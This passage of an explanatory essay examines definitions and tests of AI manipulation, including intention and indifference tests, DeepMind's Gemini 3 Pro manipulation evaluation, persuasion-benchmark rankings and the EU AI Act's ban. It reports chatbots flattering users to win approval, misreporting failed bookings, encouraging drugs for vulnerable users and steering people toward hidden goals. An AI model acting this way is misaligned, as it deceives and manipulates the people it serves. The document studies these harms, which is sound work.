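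One could also attribute intentions to the machine, as the formal tests do. But the flattery example assumed that the chatbot chooses whatever earns the most reward, and training may not produce a system like that. Ward and colleagues discuss an agent trained on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still went on to the end. By the test, the agent did not intend to get the coin, even though training had rewarded it for doing so. Similarly, a chatbot trained on approval might have learned only to praise plans. It would then keep praising them when approval was guaranteed, so by the test it would not even have intended to win approval.

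Ward and colleagues also provide a version of their test that needs no access to a system's goals. A tester guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system's behaviour changes. When a user who feared a heart attack asked GPT-4 about chewing aspirin, it urged him to call for help. When he added that an ambulance was already on its way, it advised taking the aspirin. This change suggests it had intended to get him medical help. But the method can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, then refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. By this test, GPT-4 had intended to teach him. More likely, the extra sentence made it recognise what the instructions were for or weigh the danger differently.

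A third option is to define manipulation without mentioning intention. Klenk notes that Pepp and colleagues had already discussed this option in 2022. His own proposal is the carelessness account, which he now calls the indifference criterion. He applies it to machines by looking at their function. If the function of a "watch next video" button is to keep people watching, and does not include revealing reasons to them, the button counts as manipulative whatever its designer intended.

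This criterion suits the flattering chatbot, because training favoured its replies for winning approval, whether or not they revealed anything about the plan. In early 2024, Klenk described chatbots tuned for their effect on users as a future possibility. The GPT-4o update has since shown that ratings can shape a product with hundreds of millions of users. But Klenk acknowledges that the criterion may be too broad, as it was for the recommender rewarded for clicks. Even when a chatbot trained on ratings answers accurately, it does so partly because raters liked such answers.

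### Testing for indifference

Klenk suggests checking for indifference by working out what a system would have output if it had aimed to reveal reasons to the user. If the actual output differed, that would be a sign of manipulation. But a single reply is weak evidence, as it was with the tariff assistants.

A developer could learn more by adapting the reason-tracking test to vary the quality of the plan and the user's hopes separately. Suppose the chatbot endorses strong plans in 95 of 100 conversations, whatever the user hopes to hear. It endorses weak plans in 90 of 100 conversations with users who seem to want praise, but in only 15 of 100 with users who ask for criticism. The 15 shows that it can recognise a weak plan, and the difference between 90 and 15 shows that its verdict on weak plans depends on what the user wants to hear. One accidental compliment would make little difference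 to rates measured over this many conversations.

Williams and colleagues made a similar comparison by giving their trained model the same user twice, once with character traits that implied vulnerability and once without them. The model encouraged harmful behaviour only when the traits were included. The reasons against taking drugs are no weaker for a gullible person, so a good counsellor might change her tone for such a person but would still give the same advice.

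This kind of test doesn't require deciding whether a machine has intentions. It also detects the chatbot that merely learned to praise plans and would keep doing so even if approval were guaranteed. Shkolnikov proposes a related check for deception, which tests whether a model favours a falsehood more when it brings an advantage. For the booking chatbot, a tester could compare how often it misreports a failed booking when users penalise bad news and when they don't. That would show whether the ratings affected its reports, but a chatbot that misreported equally often in both cases would still leave users without tickets.

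The test requires a standard for judging the user's reasons. A weak business plan may be easy to identify from its accounts, but it is much harder to judge whether someone should forgive her sister, and sycophancy may do more damage in such cases. The test is also looser than the indifference criterion. If most users come to prefer candour, training on their ratings could produce a chatbot whose verdicts follow the quality of every plan. This chatbot would pass the test, even though training favoured its honest replies only because users liked them. The test therefore avoids classing accurate chatbots as manipulative, but passing it does not guarantee that the next round of ratings will reward honesty.

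## Definitions in use in a laboratory evaluation and in European law

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs a test for manipulation that gives results before users are harmed. Google DeepMind ran such a test on its language model Gemini 3 Pro, counting manipulative tactics in the model's replies and measuring whether people who read the replies changed their minds. Similarly, a legal ban on manipulation needs conditions that a regulator can prove.

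### From a definition to eight cues

The evaluation takes its definition from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, call an AI system's output manipulative if it meets three conditions:

1. It is likely to convince someone to shape, reinforce or change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
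2. It works by exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics (mental shortcuts) or by misrepresenting information.
3. It is likely to subvert or degrade her cognitive autonomy, or the quality or integrity of her decision-making.

Kenton, Everitt and Susser were among the authors, but the definition does not mention a benefit to the system, an incentive or concealment, all of which their earlier work had emphasised. It also does not require a bad result, and because it includes the word "likely", a tester can judge an output before anyone has acted on it.

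El-Sayed and colleagues call bad results outcome harm and treat them separately from process harm. On their account, manipulation always causes process harm but only sometimes causes outcome harm. Rational persuasion causes no process harm but can still cause outcome harm. For example, someone might give a parent good reasons to serve a child a nutritious meal when neither knows that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. El-Sayed and colleagues concentrate on process harm partly because results depend so much on the person. Advice to track calories may help one user but endanger another who is already underweight.

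*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, which reports the Gemini studies, uses the rate of manipulative tactics as a proxy for process harm and changes in what people believe and do as a proxy for outcome harm. After consulting outside experts, the researchers chose eight tactics, or cues, from El-Sayed and colleagues' much longer list.

| Cue | What counts | Does the wording exclude warranted uses? |
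|---|---|---|
| Appeal to fear | Exaggerating or inventing dangers to produce excessive negative emotion | Yes |
| False promises | Promising a reward that is highly unlikely to come | Yes |
| Othering and maligning | Attributing bad traits to an out-group, or blaming someone unfairly | Only for blame |
| False urgency or scarcity | Pressing for a decision by emphasising limited time or supply | Only in the name |
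| Appeal to guilt | Making someone feel that she has acted badly, or would by doing nothing | No |
| Doubt in the environment | Raising questions about information from other people, institutions or the media | No |
| Doubt in perception | Questioning someone's perspective, abilities or memory | No |
| Social conformity pressure | Pressing someone to follow the norms of a person or group | No |

This definition does not count an accurate flood warning that frightens a homeowner as an appeal to fear. But if we read the definitions literally, there are false positives: the wording on guilt covers Janice's father, who made her feel guilty about embezzling money, and the wording on doubt covers a model that correctly tells someone a news story is false.

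Whoever applies the definitions may read them more sensibly. In the evaluation, the judge was another language model, which the researchers had given examples. It was right about 95% of the time on clear cases, but only 57% of the time on a harder set that included many borderline ones. On a small sample of the harder cases, its agreement with experts was 0.15, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The experts agreed even less with laypeople. Still, the judge doesn't seem to flag manipulation indiscriminately, since it found cues in 1.9% of replies in simulated conversations where the tested model only had to help someone reach a decision.

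### Nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro

The researchers ran nine studies, one for each combination of subject (public policy, finance or health) and country (the UK, the US or India), with 10,101 participants in all. Participants first gave their position on a question as a number from 0 to 100. About a third then read a set of cards, and the rest had a conversation of at least five exchanges with Gemini. In every conversation, the researchers gave Gemini a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. They told it to use the cues in half of the conversations, and not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone in the other half.

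In the finance studies, participants in the UK and US divided an imaginary 1,000 pounds or dollars between a steady fund and a risky one. Gemini promoted one of the funds, and participants then divided the money again. They could then keep a small bonus or stake it on their chosen strategy. In the studies on other topics, participants could give up part of a bonus to support a campaign group or to try a food supplement. The researchers had invented the funds, groups and supplements, and told participants so afterwards.

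In the public policy studies, cues appeared in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when it had instructions to use them and in 8.8% when it had only a goal. The researchers didn't count cues in finance or health because they had checked the judge only on policy conversations.

They measured changes of mind in two ways. Participants who started on the other side from the position that the cards or Gemini promoted counted if they crossed the midpoint. Everyone else counted if they moved at least half of the remaining distance towards that position. The published counts give these percentages:

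| Subject and change | Read cards | Gemini with a goal | Gemini told to use cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: became much surer | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: became much surer | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: became much surer | 58% | 50% | 59% |

In public policy, the instruction to use cues more than tripled their frequency, but the effects of the two Gemini conditions did not differ to a statistically significant degree. Both conditions changed more minds than the cards did. They also led more people to sign a petition (39% and 40%, compared with 34% for the cards), but they did not lead significantly more people to donate.

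Gemini had its largest effects in finance. About 60% of those who talked to it staked their bonus, compared with 52% of those who read cards. Instructing it to use cues significantly affected only how many people became much surer. In health, Gemini with only a goal made fewer people surer than the cards did. Gemini with instructions to use cues changed more people's minds than either the cards or the goal-only version. Neither version significantly affected what people did about the supplements.

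Without a count of how often Gemini used cues in health, the results don't establish that cues work better there. Participants found Gemini less knowledgeable and more repetitive in health than in the other subjects, and the researchers suspect that its safety training made it stick closely to its instructions. The health cards may also have been unusually persuasive because the researchers presented them as reviews from focus groups.

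In the policy conversations, people were more likely to change their beliefs when Gemini had maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources of information, and less likely when it had appealed to fear or guilt. Those appeals may have put people off, or Gemini may have used them more when a participant was already resisting, in which case the resistance would explain the association. The researchers call this analysis exploratory and did not correct it for multiple comparisons.

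Results also differed by country, especially between India and the other two. The researchers conclude that a developer should test a model in the places and on the subjects where people will use it.

### What the scores count

None of these percentages measures how many people Gemini manipulated. If a participant moves her money to the steady fund because Gemini explained that it spreads risk across 500 companies, she has changed her mind for a good reason, but she counts the same as someone whom Gemini frightened into it. The researchers acknowledge this, and call the measure persuasive efficacy instead of manipulative efficacy. They also suggest that conversation may have helped finance participants engage with the technical details. If so, part of the finance effect, the largest in the evaluation, came from learning. This explanation is plausible, because other experiments have found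 that conversations full of facts can shift opinion considerably.

A fourth group would help separate the two. Its members could talk to a version of Gemini that openly argued for one side, using accurate facts and none of the cues. The version given only a goal comes close to this, but it hid its goal and still used some cues.

The measure of outcome harm also does not depend on whether anyone was worse off. Gemini promoted the steady fund to some participants and the risky one to others, and a move in either direction counts. The researchers say they accepted a weaker measure than real harm because inflicting serious harm in an experiment would be unethical, because they wanted to detect lesser harms as well, and because small harms to individuals could add up to a large one for society. These are good reasons for the design, but a high score shows only that a model can change minds.

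The count of cues also misses some manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues' list includes cherry-picking (selecting the facts that favour one side), but the eight cues do not. One policy question for UK participants was whether police should use live facial recognition in public. Participants assigned to the supporting cards read that the technology helps to find missing people and deters crime. The warning that it has led to the arrest of innocent people appeared only on the opposing cards. If Gemini had made the same selection, each of its statements could have been accurate and its cue rate zero. The experiment also cannot measure the effect of such selection, because every group, including the one that read cards, received one-sided information.

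The participants may not have noticed that Gemini was trying to steer them. In the policy studies, those who talked to Gemini when it had been given only a goal rated it an average of 3.7 out of 5 for having "provided me with a balanced and objective perspective". *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* defines manipulation as covert steering towards a hidden objective, and by that definition Gemini was trying to manipulate all of these people. But when manipulation was measured by counting manipulative cues, more than 90% of Gemini's replies contained none.

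The researchers can answer that no list could be complete. They chose these eight because their experts considered them the most important signs of a threat to people's ability to deliberate, and El-Sayed and colleagues had offered the longer list only as a starting point. A developer could also check for selection by reversing omitted facts. The published evaluation has other stated limits. It covers only text, does not test models used as tools in someone else's campaign, and leaves out companionship and mental health, where emotional pressure may matter most.

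### Rankings that depend on the test

The Gemini studies tested one model, but a developer or regulator may want to know which of several models is the most manipulative. The answer seems to depend heavily on the test. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) adapted nine published tests of persuasion and ran them on the same 15 models. Most of the tests used another language model as the target, and eight of the nine gave reliable results. The average correlation between the tests' rankings was 0.25, where 1 means that two tests put the models in the same order and about 0 means that the orders are unrelated.

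Five of the eight tests involved what the researchers class as rational persuasion, such as arguing for an opinion on a social issue. The rankings from these five tests had an average correlation of 0.56 with each other. In the other three tests, the model had to convince the target of a false claim, play a con artist asking for money, or get the target to say a secret word without noticing the attempt. The rankings from these manipulative tasks had an average correlation of only 0.03 with each other and 0.06 with the other five.

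This split is suggestive, but it was not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the 18 ways they had grouped the tests. The split also depends on what counts as manipulation. In one of the five "rational" tests, the model has to persuade a reluctant target to agree to a harmless request, and it can use or ignore a list of 15 manipulative strategies.

Refusals explain some of the disagreement between the tests. Claude Fable 5.1 ranked in the top two on four of the five rational tasks and in the bottom two on all three manipulative ones. It had refused every round of the secret-word game and nearly every round as a con artist. GPT-5.6 Sol seldom refused outright, but in 64% of its attempts at the false-claim task it corrected the claim instead of defending it. When it did defend the claim, it convinced the target 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across the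 models. A model may therefore score low on a manipulative task because it is unwilling to manipulate, not because it is unable to. But leaving out direct refusals raised the average correlation between tests only to 0.34, so the tests probably differ in other ways. The targets were not people, and the ranking might change again with human targets.

The same distinction matters for the Gemini results. The 8.8% figure comes closer to measuring what the model tends to do when trying to win an argument, while the 30.3% figure also depends on how readily it follows an instruction to manipulate.

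### The European ban, clause by clause

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits certain uses of AI. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025), which translates part of the article into formal logic, quotes the ban on manipulation in paragraph 1(a). A company may not sell, deploy or use a system that meets all of these conditions:

1. **Technique.** The system uses subliminal techniques that people are not conscious of, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
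2. **Impaired decision.** The objective or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
3. **Significant harm.** This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to, whether to those people, to another person or to a group.

The first condition leaves much of the philosophical dispute unresolved. *Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) notes that people disagree about what "subliminal", "manipulative" and "deceptive" mean here. Krook's *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) reports that neither the article nor earlier EU law defines subliminal techniques. One proposed definition covers only stimuli that people can't consciously perceive, such as an image shown for less than 50 milliseconds. Under that definition, a chatbot's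 visible text would not qualify, so a case against the chatbot would have to rest on manipulative or deceptive techniques.

Those techniques must be purposeful, and commentators disagree about how much that requires. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) takes the word "purposefully" to imply absolute proof of a manipulative purpose, and describes the ban as covering only intentional, subliminal manipulation. That description is narrower than the article, which lists manipulative and deceptive techniques as alternatives to subliminal ones and mentions effects as well as objectives. Krook relies on the explanatory text of the European Parliament's 2023 draft, according to which a company need not have intended the harm. On Krook's reading, the harm must have resulted from the manipulation and been reasonably foreseeable. But Krook points out that the article still contains the word "purposefully".

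If the ban requires somebody to have planned the flattery, it does not cover the chatbot that learned to flatter its users, even if their investments do badly. If it is enough that the flattery was foreseeable, the developer has a weaker defence, because the GPT-4o episode made the risk of training on user ratings public. Krook similarly argues that well-known cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm make further cases easier to foresee.

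The condition about impaired decisions comes closest to what philosophers mean by subverting reason. It excludes an honest tariff calculation, which changes a customer's decision by informing her. But it requires a comparison with what people would otherwise have done, which is hard to establish for an individual. In the Gemini policy studies, about 15 more people in every 100 changed sides after talking to Gemini when it had been given a goal than after reading cards, but nobody can identify which people changed sides because of the conversation.

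Krook considers a case in which this difficulty arises. A Belgian man took his own life after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot, and his widow blames those conversations. He was already in despair, however, so it would be hard to attribute his death to the chatbot alone. His death also would not have served the company's aim of keeping him engaged, which makes a purpose harder to show.

The last condition covers a broader range of harm than most philosophical accounts do, because it includes harm to people other than the target. The prosecutor's investigation left the judge no worse off than she would have been without one, but it put 300 innocent people in prison. The Act would count that harm if an AI system had influenced the judge. But the ban would not apply if she had reasoned well and known how the system chose its evidence, because nothing would have impaired her decision.

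Paragraph 1(b) bans systems that exploit certain people's vulnerabilities. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) summarises these as relating to age, disability or socioeconomic circumstances, and again the exploitation must cause significant harm. The list covers kinds of people and omits many states of mind that a manipulator can use. The simulated users whom a chatbot encouraged to take drugs were gullible or dependent on it, and neither trait is on the list by itself. A regulator would have to connect the trait to a disability or to the person's circumstances, or rely on paragraph 1(a).

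### What falls below the harm threshold

According to *Beyond Accuracy*, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the prohibited practices describe significant harm as significant adverse effects on physical or psychological health, or on financial and economic interests. Damage to someone's reasoning is not listed, so a process harm falls outside the ban unless it also has one of these effects.

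The frightened insurance buyer is the clearest example, since she ended up £200 better off on average. Any benevolent manipulation that succeeds is outside the ban for the same reason. Many cases in which the target loses a little are also outside it, such as the savings app's user, who gave up £5, or the tariff customer, who paid £80 a year too much. The loss is even smaller when a companion app delays someone's goodbye by a minute or two.

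Small harms can add up across many people or over time in one person. If a company takes £5 from each of a million users, a regulator may be able to count the total loss of £5 million because the article mentions harm to a group, but the wording does not clearly say so. The 2023 draft that Krook cites includes harms that accumulate over time, and Krook worries most about chatbots that reinforce a user's low mood over months or years. Each conversation may seem insignificant, so serious harm could be very difficult to prove.

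*Beyond Accuracy* argues that the Act misses outputs that are accurate but misleading. The threshold does not fully explain this gap, because such outputs can do great damage. Suppose a chatbot persuades someone to put her savings into a worthless product by citing only the favourable facts. The harm is significant, but it is difficult to show that selecting true facts is a purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The case would be strong against the drug seller who ran two trials and showed one, because he picked the trial for its result, but weaker against a system that learned a similar habit from its training.

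### The case for a high threshold

Despite these gaps, there are good reasons to set a high threshold for a prohibition. One is that a broad ban could take useful products off the market. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that people willingly use persuasive technology to learn skills or manage their weight. They also describe a fitness coach who combines sound arguments about health with body shaming. If process harm were enough for a ban, an app that behaved like this coach would be illegal even if its users became healthier and were glad of the pressure. Someone can disapprove of the shaming and still oppose a ban.

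Another reason comes from the Gemini evaluation. When the model had a goal, it used at least one cue in 8.8% of its replies even though it was told not to deceive anyone, and people and the automated judge often disagreed about borderline cases. A ban on every use of such cues would cover a great deal of ordinary advocacy, and companies would have trouble predicting which replies broke the law.

El-Sayed and colleagues favor the opposite emphasis. They argue that people agree more widely that manipulation is wrong than they do about which results are harmful, and that developers can act on the process directly, while results have many other causes. Exploiting someone's biases also makes a bad decision more likely, so reducing process harm should prevent some outcome harm. This is a strong argument for developers to focus on the process when they test and train a model. It is a less convincing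 argument for a ban, because people who agree that manipulation is wrong may still disagree about whether a particular reply is manipulative.

Even with a high threshold, a regulator does not have to wait for a disaster, because reasonably likely harm is enough. But if significant harm is as hard to prove as Krook thinks, the ban may seldom apply even to serious cases. The argument for keeping it narrow then depends on other rules covering the cases it misses. Krook looks to consumer protection, data protection and medical device law, but doubts that telling users they are talking to an AI would do much, because people can form a close attachment to a chatbot even when they know it is an AI.

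The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories commit to assessing the most capable models for harmful manipulation. These assessments can look for problems that would not justify a ban, but how much they reveal depends on the tests used. Dementaviciute and colleagues advise regulators to ask which tasks a developer used, what it told the model to do and how it scored refusals. Otherwise, a company could report a score of zero as evidence that its model cannot manipulate, even though the model had refused every round of the secret-word game.
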